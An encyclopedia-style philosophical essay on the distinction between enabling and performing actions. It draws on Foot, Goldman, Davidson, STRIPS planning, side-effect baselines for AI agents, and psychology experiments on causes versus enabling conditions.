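# Making an Action Possible and Performing It

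## What it means to make an action possible and to perform it

To enable an action is to make it possible, or to remove something that blocks it, without thereby bringing it about. To perform an action is to carry it out; some authors write "actualizing" instead. A locksmith who teaches a class in opening safes may enable a student to commit a burglary, but the locksmith does not perform it. The distinction matters in the philosophy of action, theories of causation, ethics and law. It has also come to matter to people who design AI agents, some of whom want to penalize an agent for what it becomes able to do as well as for what it does.

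### The sluice gate

A locked sluice gate holds water above a field. In case A, Ana cuts a key that fits the lock and puts it in her pocket. She may or may not come back later and open the gate. In case B, she cuts the same key and gives it to Ben, who may or may not open the gate. In case C, the lock has rusted away and only a wedge keeps the gate shut. Ana pulls out the wedge, and the water pushes the gate open and runs over the field. It does not yet matter whether the flood ruins a crop or ends a drought.

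The three cases differ in what Ana enables and in what stands between her act and the flood. In case A, she has the key in her pocket and enables her own later act, so the flood still depends on a further decision of hers. In case B, Ben has the key and she enables his act, so the flood depends on his decision. This makes Ben an intervening agent, someone whose own choice lies between the enabling act and the outcome. In case C, she enables a process already under way, since the water has been pressing on the gate all along, and once the wedge is out the flood doesn't depend on any further decision.

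She also performs an action each time, whether she cuts a key, hands one over, or pulls out a wedge. An act can therefore be a performance under one description (cutting a key) and also enable a further action (opening the gate).

A barrier is anything that stops a process or an agent from producing an outcome. The wedge is a barrier to the water, and the lock is a barrier to both the water and Ben. The key removes the lock as a barrier only for Ben.

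Case C is hard to describe in these terms. Many people would say that Ana opened the gate, or that she flooded the field, and on either description she performed what she was supposed only to have enabled. The philosopher Philippa Foot classified such cases differently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, she held that an agent can initiate a harmful sequence, sustain one that would otherwise have stopped, enable one by removing a barrier that would have halted it, or forbear to prevent one. Foot counts initiating and sustaining as doing harm, and enabling and forbearing as allowing it. Philosophers disagree about how much moral weight her classification can bear.

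An option is an action that an agent has the skill, means and opportunity to take, now or later, and to exercise an option is to take the action. Ana has the option of opening the gate once she pockets the key, but she exercises it only if she turns the key in the lock. The philosopher John Maier bases his theory of agency on options. Kikkert and Vetter (2024), in *‘Options and Agency’ by John T. Maier*, report that he accepts only two principles governing them: if an act is an option for an agent, then it is possible that the agent does it, and if the agent did it, then it was an option. Neither principle requires an agent to exercise an option, and for Maier, to be a free agent is to have options that one does not exercise.

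### Two kinds of effect, and what to compare them with

An act's enabling effect is the change it makes to what some agent could achieve. Its actual effect is the change it makes to what happens, or to the probabilities of what happens, given how everyone will in fact behave. Suppose nobody can open the gate without a key, and Ben, who has no quarrel with the farmer, is 2 per cent likely to open it if he has one. When Ana hands him the key, the chance of a flood if Ben tried to cause one rises from 0 to about 100 per cent, while the chance that there will be a flood rises from 0 to 2 per cent.

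An enabling effect is always relative to a particular agent. If there is only one key, Ana gives Ben an option by handing it over and loses that option herself. Enabling a process need not have a positive enabling effect for anybody. Before Ana touches the wedge, she can have either a flooded field or a dry one. Once the water is through, she can no longer have a dry one, so she has enabled the water to flow but reduced her own options.

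Both effects are changes, and a change has to be measured against something. The usual choice is the inaction baseline, the course of events if the agent had done nothing. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares this baseline with others as ways to penalise a learning agent for needless disruption. One alternative is the state in which the agent started. In the paper's toy restaurant, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer, who eats it. Nobody can undo the eating, so an agent judged against the starting state is penalised when the customer eats, and it learns to take the dish off the belt. The inaction baseline avoids this problem because the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway. Likewise, if the river will come over the top of the gate on Thursday whatever anyone does, the flood is a change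 from Monday but not an effect of anything Ana did.

Another candidate, the stepwise baseline, is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing at her latest step, given everything she had done before. Suppose Ana cuts the key on Monday and turns it on Friday. Friday's baseline already includes the key, so the new option is attributed to Monday's act and the flood to Friday's. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a comparison made immediately after the act misses delayed effects, as when an agent puts a vase on a moving belt and the vase is still intact. To capture these effects, they run two worlds forward, one with the act and one without it, with the agent doing nothing further in either.

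The sluice cases come apart under that treatment. Run case C forward with Ana idle and the field floods. Run case A forward with Ana idle and the field stays dry, because the only person who would open the gate is the one whom the procedure holds still. Case B turns on Ben, whom the procedure leaves free to behave as he otherwise would. (The result for case A is not the actual effect as defined above, which takes in Ana's own future conduct along with everyone else's. If she is certain to come back on Friday, the flood is an actual effect of cutting the key on Monday.)

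"Doing nothing" can be defined in more than one way. Krakovna and colleagues have the agent take a null action at every step, and they mention an earlier proposal in which nobody ever switches the agent on. With people, the choice of definition can change whether an outcome would have happened anyway. In an example of Shelly Kagan's, a king refuses food to his younger brother, who has squandered his inheritance, and the brother starves. The brother would also have starved if the king had sat idle, but if the king had never existed, the brother would have inherited the throne and presumably survived.

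### General and specific ability

Ana supplies only one of the several things that give Ben his option in case B. He already knows how to turn a key. Philosophers distinguish this kind of general ability from a specific ability, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) illustrates the difference with a trained tennis player. When she is at the service line with a ball and racquet, she has the specific ability to serve, because every prerequisite is in place and serving is an option for her. When she is miles from any court without a racquet, she has only the general ability. Similarly, Ben has only the general ability to turn a key when he is at home without one, and he has the specific ability when he is at the gate with the key in his hand.

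J. L. Austin found much the same division in the word "can". Kittle (2022) reports in *On General and Non-General Abilities* that Austin thought people sometimes use the word to ascribe an ability alone, sometimes an opportunity alone, and sometimes both. Alfred Mele is able to golf, though he has not golfed for years, but he is not able to golf just now because he is in his office, which is too small for a golf course. Opportunity without ability is just as common. In Kittle's example, a British citizen is able to apply for a British passport whether or not he could fill in the form.

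So Ana could also have enabled Ben by teaching him. If Ben had never seen a lock, a lesson would have given him the general ability he lacked, and the key alone would not have enabled him to open the lock.

According to the conditional analysis, the best-known theory of ability, Ben is able to open the gate if and only if he would open it if he tried. Philosophers have raised many objections to this theory, but it helps show why Ben's ability to open the gate is distinct from how likely he is to open it. The key changes what would happen if he tried, though it may have very little effect on whether he tries.

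Kittle's contribution is to distinguish two meanings of "general". An ability can be general in that someone can have it without having the opportunity to use it. It can also be general in that it holds across a wide range of circumstances, and he argues that some writers on free will have confused the two. He imagines four people who can memorise a shuffled pack of cards, but only to music. Marvin needs one particular song, Mary any heavy metal, Marty any classical music, and Margot any music at all. In a silent room, none of them has the opportunity, but each still has an ability. Their abilities are clearly different, because one would test for them in different circumstances, and Kittle takes those circumstances to be part of what defines each ability. "Able to open the gate" is then short for something like "able to open the gate with this key, in daylight, when the water is low".

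If the description of an ability can include any circumstances, then a mediocre tennis player has the ability to beat a grand slam champion who is anaesthetised, hobbled and seriously ill. Kittle accepts this consequence. He says that this is a genuine ability, distinct from the ability to beat a champion, and that a kidnapper with a grudge might have good reason to look for someone who has it. He may be right, but anyone could then add abilities by writing more descriptions, and a count of the abilities that Ana has given Ben would mean nothing. Anyone who wants a formal measure has to fix the list in advance, as Krakovna and colleagues do when they average over every state that their small worlds can be in.

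### What would make the line principled

Two questions about enabling and performing are easy to confuse: whether the line between them is principled, and whether an act's enabling effect and its actual effect can differ greatly in size. Answering one doesn't answer the other. The line could be sharp even if the two effects were always about equal, for example because people who get a key reliably use it. There could also be an enormous gap between what Ben could do and what he will do even if the line were vague and case C fell somewhere in the middle. The 2 per cent figure above is made up, so it is no evidence either way.

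The word "principled" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the line can be drawn from the facts alone, so that people who agreed about what happened would draw it in the same place even if they disagreed about what was good or who was to blame. It could mean that nobody can move an act across the line by describing the act in different words. Or it could mean that the line is morally relevant, so that the side an act falls on bears on whether the act was justified. A line may pass one of these tests and fail another.

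Jonathan Bennett distinguished doing from allowing by facts alone, without appeal to values. On his account, an agent is positively relevant to an outcome if it would have followed from only a minority of the things she could have done just then. Otherwise she is negatively relevant. Someone who pours salt on a slug is positively relevant to its death, while someone who leaves it in the path of a car is negatively relevant, because nearly everything else she could have done would also have left it there. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on doing and allowing, most people conclude that a difference of this kind has no moral weight in itself. Bennett agreed, and saw no moral difference between killing and letting die when they are equally hard to avoid and all else is equal.

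The facts also do not single out one line between doing and allowing. In case C, most of the ways Ana could have spent her minute at the gate would have left the wedge in place, so on Bennett's count she is positively relevant to the flood, which is his counterpart of doing. Foot also goes by the course of events, but she classes removing a barrier as allowing.

A definition can fail in the opposite way, by including the moral verdict. If killing is worse than letting die by definition, the question whether it is worse has a trivial answer. Such a definition also misclassifies clear cases. Parents who do not feed their children let them die, even though this is appalling, and a person who kills in self-defence still kills, even if the killing is justified.

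People who try to specify a cautious AI system face a related difficulty. Arbital's *Low impact*, an article in an online encyclopaedia, gives the example of a system told to paint all cars pink and change as little else as possible. Owners will notice that their cars are pink, and that ought not to count against the system. If the paint consists of self-replicating nanomachines, they will go on replicating, and that ought to count heavily against it. Both are further consequences of the painting. The obvious difference is that people are content with the first and would be horrified by the second, but a boundary drawn on that basis depends on values. The article leaves open whether a value-free boundary exists.

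Redescribing an action raises a separate problem for Maier's theory of options. A darts player has the option of hitting the board, but she lacks the control to pick out one exact point on it, so she cannot sensibly deliberate about hitting that point. Maier therefore denies that she has the option of hitting any particular point. But when she throws, the dart hits some exact point, and by the principle that whatever an agent did was an option for her, hitting that point was an option. Kikkert and Vetter conclude that the account is unstable.

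The same problem arises with the gate. Suppose Ben already carries a ring of a hundred unlabelled keys, only the thirty-seventh of which fits, and he will have time to try one. Ana tells him which key fits. Ben could already have turned that key, but he could not have opened the gate on purpose without knowing which one to use. Both descriptions apply to the same movement of his hand, so whether Ana made his action possible depends on whether we call it turning the key or opening the gate on purpose.

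The same can happen when someone redescribes the outcome. The distinction between making an outcome certain and merely making it possible rests on facts about probabilities, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry grants that it is morally significant. The entry denies, however, that it is the distinction between doing and allowing, since a poisoner whose doses had a 20 per cent chance of failing has still killed. Suppose again that the river will come over the gate on Thursday regardless, and that Ana pulls out the wedge on Monday. If the outcome is described as "the field floods this week", she adds nothing to its probability, which was already 1, but if it is described as "the field floods on Monday", she raises its probability from 0 to 1.

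## Preparatory steps and the act they serve

On Monday Ana cuts the key, and on Friday she turns it in the lock and the water pushes the gate open. She did both in order to open the gate, so her purpose does not distinguish the two acts. The word "by" distinguishes them, because she opened the gate by turning the key, not by cutting it. The philosopher Alvin Goldman built a theory around this use of "by" in *A Theory of Human Action* (1970), and it suits case A, in which one person prepares and then acts.

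### Doing one thing by doing another

In Goldman's terms, one act generates another when the agent does the second by doing the first. Pfeifer (1989), in *Actions and Other Events*, sets out the conditions for this relation. No act generates itself, since nobody turns on a light by turning on that light. The relation is asymmetric, so if John turns on the light by flipping the switch, he does not flip the switch by turning on the light. It is also transitive, so if he alerts a prowler by turning on the light, he alerts the prowler by flipping the switch. Neither act is subsequent to the other, in that it would be wrong to say that John did one and later did the other. Goldman also excludes acts that someone merely does at the same time, such as whistling "Dixie" while firing a gun, because the person does not fire the gun by whistling.

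There are four kinds of generation on this account. An act may cause an effect, so that the agent also performs the act of causing it, as when John turns on the light by flipping the switch. A rule may make one act count as another, as when a driver signals a turn by putting an arm out of the window. The circumstances may be enough without any rule or further effect. For example, if George has just jumped six feet, anyone who jumps six feet three inches outjumps him. Or the second act may be the first with its manner specified, as when someone who runs a mile also runs it at eight miles an hour. An enabling act belongs to none of these kinds, because it only brings about a condition for a later act.

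Some everyday pairs are easy to sort. Flipping a switch and turning on a light pass every test, but buying a stamp and posting a letter do not. Nobody posts a letter by buying a stamp, and we can correctly say that someone bought the stamp and later posted the letter. Buying the stamp makes it possible to post the letter, but the buyer still has to take it to the box.

Setting an alarm clock and waking the household is a less obvious case, because eight hours may pass between the two. Still, a father who sets the alarm at ten and sleeps until it rings has woken everyone by setting it, and he does nothing later to wake them. Philosophers usually discuss such delays using a killing, such as one in which Donald shoots Alvin at noon and Alvin dies at midnight. Goldman (1994), in *Action and Crime*, reports that people who share his view of acts usually take the killing to last from the shot to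 the death, while their opponents take it to be over once the finger has moved. Both views have implications that sound wrong. The first implies that a queen who poisons someone and dies before he does is still killing him when she is dead, and the second implies that her victim dies several hours after she has killed him. Whichever view is right, Donald has nothing further to do after noon. A delay by itself does not turn an act into preparation, so the condition about "later" has to concern what the agent does later, however long the effects take.

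The driver's raised arm is a harder case for Goldman. Pfeifer argues that the driver can signal by raising his arm and, at the same moment, raise his arm by signalling. Suppose he has bet a passenger that he can put his arm out of the window without anyone on the pavement finding it odd, and he does it by signalling for a turn. Then either generation does not always run one way, or "by" has more than one sense. Goldman can take the second view, as he already does about a pianist who plays a C-major chord by playing C, E and G together. He calls this the "by" of composition and distinguishes it from generation. He also admits that his analysis of generation may have had flaws, though he thinks there is a real relation to analyse. That seems fair, since we can see that the stamp and the switch are different without a finished analysis.

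Philosophers also disagree about how many acts there are. G. E. M. Anscombe described a man who moves his arm, operates a pump, refills a house's water supply and so poisons the people inside. She held that he performs one action, not four. In a similar case, Donald Davidson likewise took flipping a switch, turning on a light and alerting a prowler to be a single act under several descriptions. Goldman counts several acts because he thinks they have different properties. If Ned's piano playing puts Dolly to sleep and wakes Molly in another room, his playing wakes Molly, but it seems false that his putting Dolly to sleep wakes her. Beardsley (1975), in *Actions and Events*, holds an intermediate view, on which only causal generation gives distinct acts.

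Davidson would say that turning the key and opening the gate are one act, and Goldman would say that they are two acts, one of which generates the other. This dispute does not matter much for case A. Both have to treat cutting the key as a separate act, because Ana finished it on Monday, before she began on the lock.

### Preconditions and effects

Computer scientists who write planning programs rely on the enabling relation. STRIPS, which Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson described in 1971, planned sequences of actions for a robot. It modeled each action as a set of preconditions that must hold before the robot can take the action, a list of facts that the action makes true, and a list of facts that it makes false. In that form, with some details omitted, Ana's plan looks like this.

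| Action | Preconditions | Becomes true | Becomes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the key | Ana is at home; she has a blank key | She has a key that fits | She has a blank key |
| Walk to the gate | Ana is at home | She is at the gate | She is at home |
| Turn the key | Ana is at the gate; she has a key that fits; the gate is locked | The gate is open | The gate is locked |

STRIPS compares the goal with the present state and looks for actions that would remove the differences. If the goal is an open gate, turning the key is the action that makes it true. Two of that action's preconditions do not yet hold, since Ana is at home without a key, so the program makes them new goals and finds the actions that achieve them, cutting the key and walking to the gate. In this scheme, one action enables another if it makes one of the other's preconditions true. The last column also matters, because if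 Ana has only one blank, cutting this key means she can't cut a key to any other lock.

The table has no row for opening the gate. The open gate is simply an effect of turning the key, and a programmer could list the flooded field as another. STRIPS thus represents preparation as a link between two actions, while the programmer writes an action's results into the description of that action alone.

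Working out the plan behind another person's question requires both generation and enablement. Pollack (1986), in *A Model of Plan Inference That Distinguishes Between the Beliefs of Actors and Observers*, describes SPIRIT, a small demonstration program that answers questions about computer mail. She takes generation from Goldman and defines enablement alongside it. In her mail system, a user deletes the current message by typing DEL and a full stop, so typing the command generates deleting the message. Typing HEADER 15 makes message 15 the current one, which enables the user to delete it by typing the delete command. An agent who performs a generating act has thereby performed the act it generates, whereas an agent who performs an enabling act still has to do something more. This criterion separates the alarm clock from the stamp without considering how much time passes.

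Her definition of enablement involves three acts, while most writers on planning use two. The user could always type the delete command, but HEADER 15 makes typing it amount to deleting message 15. Similarly, suppose the gate is both locked and wedged shut. Ana cannot turn the lock without a key that fits. Cutting the key makes it possible for her to turn the lock, but the gate stays shut while the wedge is in place. If she pulls out the wedge beforehand, turning the lock amounts to opening the gate.

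Pollack writes the general relation as CGEN(α, β, C), which means that acts of type α, performed when condition C holds, generate acts of type β. For the gate, α is turning the key, β is opening the gate, and C is the condition that the key fits and nothing else holds the gate shut. She notes that a planner could read the formula as a recipe, with β as the act to perform, C as the preconditions and α as the way to perform it. Ana can prepare by making C true, or by putting herself in a position to do α.

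The difference affects what a helpful answer would be. In one of Pollack's examples, a user wants to stop Tom from reading a mail file and asks how to make the file readable by faculty only. If the system has no such setting, the user cannot take the intended step, and Pollack calls that step unexecutable. If the setting exists but Tom is the system manager, to whom file permissions do not apply, the user can take the step and Tom will read the file anyway. She calls that plan ill-formed. (The paper deals in detail only with plans in which every act generates another, so it defines enablement without putting it to much work.)

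### Stretching an act and dividing it

So far we have taken the list of acts as given. The table has a row for turning the key because its author chose to include one, and there are two reasons to worry about that choice.

Joel Feinberg called one of them the accordion effect. In his example, Peter opens a door and startles Paul, who has a heart attack and dies. We can say that Peter's opening the door caused the death, that his startling Paul caused it, or simply that Peter killed Paul. The description of what Peter did can expand to include the results or contract to omit them. Davidson states the principle as "an agent causes what his actions cause". By the same principle, Ana moved her hand, turned a key, opened a gate, flooded a field and perhaps ruined a farmer.

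The distinction between preparing and performing still holds when we describe Friday's act by its effects, since Ana does each of these things by doing the one before it and has nothing further to do. It is harder to maintain when we describe Monday's act the same way. Cutting the key is one of the causes of the flood, so on Davidson's principle Ana caused the flood by something she did on Monday, and her preparation begins to look like performing the action.

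Feinberg's version is narrower. Fockner (2013), in *What is the accordion effect?*, drawing on an article by Michael Bratman, explains that Feinberg required a specific causal verb that is true of the agent, such as "kill" for causing a death. English has no such verb for causing an accident, so Feinberg's version does not cover a driver who causes one by running a stop light. Even an existing verb may not fit when the effect passes through another person's choice, since causing someone to move his finger is not moving his finger. By Feinberg's standard Ana did not flood the field on Monday, although she did something that helped to cause the flood. That is the right answer, but it depends too much on the verb. "Ana ruined the farmer when she cut that key" sounds acceptable, or nearly so, even though cutting the key is just as preparatory under that description. Bratman found Feinberg's dependence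 on language artificial. Fockner defends Feinberg by saying that he was working backwards from sentences such as "Peter killed Paul" to the causation implicit in them. If so, Feinberg was not using verbs to propose where acts end, and they can't settle where Ana's act ended.

The other worry is that any act can be divided into smaller steps. At a coarse level, Ana cuts the key and then opens the gate, and walking to the gate and putting the key in the lock are parts of opening it. At a finer level, she cuts the key, walks to the gate, puts the key in the lock and turns it. Now only the turning counts as opening the gate, and walking to the gate and inserting the key have become preparation. Suppose also that the key has to turn ninety degrees to free the bolt, and Ana turns it eighty degrees and then ten more. At eighty degrees the gate is still locked and she can still change her mind. The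 first eighty degrees bring about a condition for the last ten, so they are preparatory too. One could keep dividing the turn until performing the act had shrunk almost to an instant and everything before it was enabling.

The reasoning at each of these levels is sound. Turning the key through eighty degrees enables Ana to turn it through the last ten. It is also part of turning the key, much as playing the E is part of playing the chord. The two claims seem to conflict only when somebody asks whether the first eighty degrees were preparation without saying for what.

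### Where the division might stop

The simplest remedy is to fix the description first. Programmers do this when they list the actions available to a planning program before it starts to search. Once "turn the key" and "open the gate" are both on the list, it is settled how each earlier step relates to them. The programmer can choose the entries for convenience, as long as the robot can carry out each one. It is harder to leave the choice to convenience when somebody has an interest in the answer. Criminal law, for example, has to separate preparing a crime from attempting it. The defence could describe the crime narrowly and the prosecution broadly, and each would classify the same movements correctly under its own description.

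Perhaps the description could come from the agent's bodily movements. An act is basic if the agent does not do it by doing anything else. Goldman puts a basic act at the root of each tree of generated acts. The standard example he gives is a bodily movement, such as John's moving his finger. Davidson held that "We never do more than move our bodies; the rest is up to nature."

This does help with the accordion effect. Ana's filing movements on Monday are at the root of one tree, with cutting the key above them. Her turn of the wrist on Friday is at the root of another, with opening the gate and flooding the field above it. Generation relates acts within a tree, while enabling relates acts in different trees. However far we stretch the description of Monday's act, its root is still a movement Ana made on Monday, and she still had to do something on Friday to flood the field.

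Appealing to basic acts does much less to stop us dividing an action into smaller parts, since the first half of a turn of the wrist is also a bodily movement. Feinberg thought that simple actions, such as raising one's arm, have no causal components, so that we cannot reduce "she raised her arm" to "she contracted her muscles and thereby caused her arm to rise". He may be right, but his point concerns causes and their results, and we can still divide the arm's rise into smaller movements.

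Philosophers also disagree about which acts are basic. McGinn, in *Action and Trying*, replies to Davidson that a person with paralysis may try to move an arm and fail, so even moving one's body is partly up to nature. He suggests that it might be more accurate to say we never do more than try. In contrast, a passage on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2011) argues that walking, skiing and hammering are bodily activities that extend beyond the body, and that hammering is more than moving and thereby causing a hammer to move. If that is right, turning a key might be as basic as turning a wrist. Baier, in *Ways and Means*, rejects Goldman's kind of analysis altogether. By her account, he defines a basic action as one whose performance does not depend on knowing how one act generates another. On that definition, whether an act is basic may depend on what the agent knows as well as how her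 body moves.

A more promising idea is that Ana is preparing until the last point at which she can stop, and after that she has acted. This point depends on facts about Ana and the lock, not on how anyone describes them, and it matters to a farmer who hopes to talk her out of it. At eighty degrees she can still turn the key back, but at ninety the bolt is free and she can no longer stop the water. Because she needs a moment to react, her last chance to stop comes slightly before the bolt is free. The performance would then have to begin just as she loses control of it, which is a strange point for an action to begin.

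The bigger difficulty is that the last stopping point depends on the outcome. Suppose the water needs an hour to cover the field, and a winch beside the gate would let Ana close it again during the first half hour. Her last chance to prevent the gate from opening comes while she is turning the key, but her last chance to prevent the flood comes half an hour later. Turning the key would therefore count as performing if the act is opening the gate and as preparing if the act is flooding the field. Yet she floods the field by turning the key and does not have to do anything more. If someone had removed the winch that morning, turning the key would have counted as performing under both descriptions. The last stopping point marks when an outcome leaves the agent's control, but we cannot use it to determine which act was preparation and which was performance.

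People who agree about what Ana did, and on two descriptions of it, can therefore say whether one act generates the other, enables it or is part of it, without judging whether the flood was good. In that sense, the line between making an act possible and performing it is principled. But the line changes with the descriptions, and appealing to basic acts or the last stopping point cannot prevent this.

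## Causes and enabling conditions

The field floods on Friday because Ana cut the key on Monday and turned it on Friday. If she had skipped either step, the field would have stayed dry. Many people would still call turning the key the cause of the flood and say that cutting it only made the flood possible. If causes and enabling conditions are different kinds of thing, we might be able to use causation to distinguish acts that enable an action from acts that perform it, regardless of how people prefer to describe them.

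### The match and the oxygen

Someone strikes a match in a barn and a fire starts. The fire needed the match, and it also needed oxygen, but most people would name only the match as the cause. Halpern and Hitchcock (2013), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, write the case as an equation. Let M be 1 if the match is lit and 0 if it isn't, let O be 1 if there is oxygen, and let F be 1 if there is a fire. Then

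F = min(M, O)

so F takes the smaller of the two values, and there is a fire only when both are 1. Setting M to 0 prevents the fire, and so does setting O to 0. We could swap the letters M and O and have the same equation, so it can't tell us which of the two is the cause.

John Stuart Mill argued in the nineteenth century that the real cause of an event is the whole set of its conditions, and that, philosophically, we have no "right to give the name of cause" to just one of them. David Lewis, who analysed causation in terms of what would have happened without the cause, called singling out one cause "invidious discrimination" and said he had nothing to say about the principles behind it.

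The gate cases also have this structure. In case C, the field floods only if the water is pressing and the wedge is out, and in case B, only if Ben has a key and turns it. By Mill's reasoning, Ana's giving Ben the key is as much a part of the cause as his turning it.

Mill is right that the match and the oxygen are equally necessary. But they can still differ in other ways, and people who reply to Mill have proposed several.

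### What is normal

The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré replied in 1959 that people pick out causes quite systematically, looking for whatever was abnormal or for a deliberate human act. Oxygen is present whether or not a barn burns, so it is a mere condition. *Causes versus enabling conditions* (Cheng and Novick, 1991) quotes Hart and Honoré's reversed case, in which a laboratory takes precautions to exclude oxygen during an experiment. If oxygen gets in and a fire breaks out, it would not be absurd to call the oxygen the cause.

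Halpern and Hitchcock turn this idea into a rule. They keep the equation and add an ordering of situations from more to less normal. To show that the match was a cause, we need a situation with no lit match and no fire. This situation, which they call a witness, must be at least as normal as what actually happened. Air with no lit match is normal, so the match counts as a cause. A lit match in a barn without oxygen is much less normal than the actual fire, so the oxygen does not count. In the laboratory, the absence of oxygen is normal, so the oxygen counts too.

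The philosopher Jonathan Livengood suggested to them that the match might still be the primary cause in the laboratory, because the match changes while the oxygen is merely present. They answer that a different ordering would represent his view. They deliberately made the framework flexible so that people can use it to state their disagreements, but this also means it can't settle them.

Water normally presses on the gate and the wedge normally holds it shut, so Ana's pull caused the flood and the water was a condition. But suppose Ana's job is to pull the wedge every Monday, when the channel behind the gate is normally dry, and this Monday somebody has filled the channel. Now the water looks like the cause and the pull looks like a condition, although the water pushes the gate open in the same way in both cases.

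There is good evidence that people's judgements about causes follow norms. In an experiment by Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser, which Halpern and Hitchcock describe, a receptionist keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants are allowed to take them and professors are not, but both usually do. One morning an assistant and Professor Smith each take a pen, and later the receptionist has no pen to write down an important message. Each participant rated one of two statements from −3 (completely disagree) to +3 (completely agree). "Professor Smith caused the problem" averaged 2.2, while the same statement about the assistant averaged −1.2.

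Justin Sytsma, Livengood and David Rose repeated the experiment on a scale from 1 to 7 and found a smaller gap, with ratings of 4.05 for the professor and 2.51 for the assistant. The midpoint is 4, so participants hardly agreed that the professor had caused the problem. When the story was changed so that professors could take pens as well, the professor's rating fell to 3.0 and the assistant's rose to 3.53, even though the assistant's act was the same.

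On this account, two people can agree on everything that happened to the pens and still disagree about the cause, because they disagree about who was allowed to take one. Halpern and Hitchcock accept this. They think the equations are objective once someone has chosen suitable variables, but that "the cause" is partly a matter of norms because people use the phrase to assign responsibility. That may be a good account of how people talk, but it cannot distinguish causes from enabling conditions on the facts alone.

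### Which cases we compare

Cheng and Novick think that normality is the wrong explanation. On their account, someone who asks for the cause of a fire has a set of cases in mind, such as this barn on other days, and wants to know what made the difference. For a factor i, they calculate

ΔP = P(effect when i is present) − P(effect when i is absent)

over that set of cases, which they call the focal set. A factor is a cause if its presence makes the effect noticeably more likely. In the barn, oxygen is present every day, so there are no cases without it and we cannot calculate the second term. Oxygen counts as an enabling condition because it does make a difference in some other set of cases. A stone on the barn floor makes no difference in any set, so it is irrelevant. Now suppose that a flame burns throughout every run of the laboratory experiment and that oxygen gets in during one of them.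 Oxygen varies across those runs and the flame doesn't, so they swap roles.

To test this explanation against one based on normality, Cheng and Novick gave 78 students two stories about plants. In one, corn matured in some of a farmer's fields but not others, and the fields differed only in soil nutrients. In the other, dandelions grew in the open parts of a yard but not under the trees, and only the sunlight differed. Each story had one version in which the good soil or the sunlight was common and one in which it was rare.

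| Story | Called nutrients a cause | Called sunlight a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Corn, where nutrients varied | 90% | 12% |
| Dandelions, where sunlight varied | 7% | 93% |

All the students knew that plants need both water and the factor that varied. Water was the same everywhere in both stories, and 84 per cent called it a mere condition. Whether the varying factor was common or rare made no discernible difference. These figures exclude the 11 to 17 per cent of students on each problem who had not compared the cases that Cheng and Novick intended, but including them did not change the pattern.

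Another possibility is that enabling conditions are causes too obvious to mention. Cheng and Novick tested this on 76 students, using a scenario in which someone asks why Joan's garden grows better than her neighbours' gardens. The questioner was either Joan's mother or a visiting alien who knows very little about plants. Students answering as Joan mentioned sunlight more often to the alien (26 per cent) than to the mother (5 per cent). But when Cheng and Novick asked them to classify sunlight, similar proportions called it a cause in the alien version (18 per cent) and the mother version (21 per cent). The questioner's knowledge therefore affected what students said but not how they classified sunlight.

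These results seem to conflict with the pen case, where a norm clearly mattered. But they may be compatible, because nobody in the cornfield case broke a rule, and Cheng and Novick say that they are concerned with causality rather than responsibility. Perhaps a rule affects the answer only by suggesting which cases to compare, such as mornings when everyone followed the policy.

On the made-up figures from earlier, Ana's handing over the key raises the chance of a flood from 0 to 2 per cent, so ΔP, the actual effect of her act, is 0.02. Ben's turning the key raises the chance from 0 to 1. Cheng and Novick leave the threshold for a "noticeable" difference to experiment, and 0.02 may well fall below it. But if Ben were 90 per cent likely to use the key, the same handover would be a cause. In case C, if we compare days when the water was pressing on the gate, pulling out the wedge is a cause.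 If we compare several unwedged gates, only some of which have water behind them, the water is the cause and the missing wedge is the condition. The answer depends on which question someone is interested in, and once people agree on the question, they can settle it by counting cases.

### What must follow and what may follow

In *Naive causality*, Goldvarg and Johnson-Laird (2001) argue that "cause" and "allow" differ in meaning. "A causes B" is consistent with both happening, neither happening, or B happening without A, but not with A happening without B. A stronger sense of "cause" also rules out B without A. In *Causal reasoning with mental models*, Khemlani, Barbey and Johnson-Laird (2014) define enabling in similar terms. A enables B if, given A, B can occur, so A may also happen without B.

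In a dry barn full of air, a lit match dropped in the hay always starts a fire, but oxygen is present every day without one. The match therefore causes the fire and the oxygen enables it. In the laboratory with the permanent flame, oxygen cannot be present without a fire, so oxygen is the cause. These results depend on holding the air fixed in the barn and the flame fixed in the laboratory. The equation F = min(M, O) also permits a lit match with no oxygen and no fire, and if we count that possibility, the match only enables the fire. So this account also depends on which possibilities someone has in mind, though it doesn't require a view about what is proper or allowed.

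It sorts the gate cases better than the other two accounts. Ben might leave the key in a drawer, so handing it to him enables the flood. Ana might do the same, so cutting the key for herself also enables it. In case C, removing the wedge while the water presses is certain to release a flood, so she causes one. The account's weak point is the word "possible". If Ben is certain to use the key, then in one sense it is no longer possible for the field to stay dry once he has it. To count case B as enabling, the account has to use "possible" for what Ben could do, even when everybody knows what he will do.

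*Causes, Enablers and the Law* (Frosch, Cowley-Cunningham and Johnson-Laird, 2019) reports three experiments in which people distinguished causes from enablers, although many theories in law, philosophy and psychology give the two terms the same meaning. *Causation, the Law, and Mental Models* (Johnson-Laird and Bucciarelli, 2023) proposes a separate legal test for each. The students in the plant experiments also drew the distinction, so the fact that people draw it doesn't favour this explanation over covariation.

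### Pushing and letting

In *Representing Causation*, Wolff (2007) distinguishes causing from enabling by the forces involved. His model, based on a proposal by the linguist Leonard Talmy, has an affector, which exerts a force, and a patient, which the force acts on. The affector causes a result if the patient was not tending towards it and a contrary force from the affector takes it there, as when wind blows a boat off course and it reaches a buoy it wasn't heading for. The affector enables a result if the patient was already tending towards it and the affector's force points the same way, as when a boat heading for a buoy reaches it with the wind behind it.

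Wolff tested the model by asking people to categorise 3-D animations in which a physics simulator calculated each object's path from the forces on it. The first three experiments showed that people based their judgements on several forces rather than one. In *Learning Causal Structure from Reasoning*, Barbey and Wolff (2007) then asked people to combine two or three causal relations into one. A version of the model that links forces into chains consistently predicted the overall relation people inferred.

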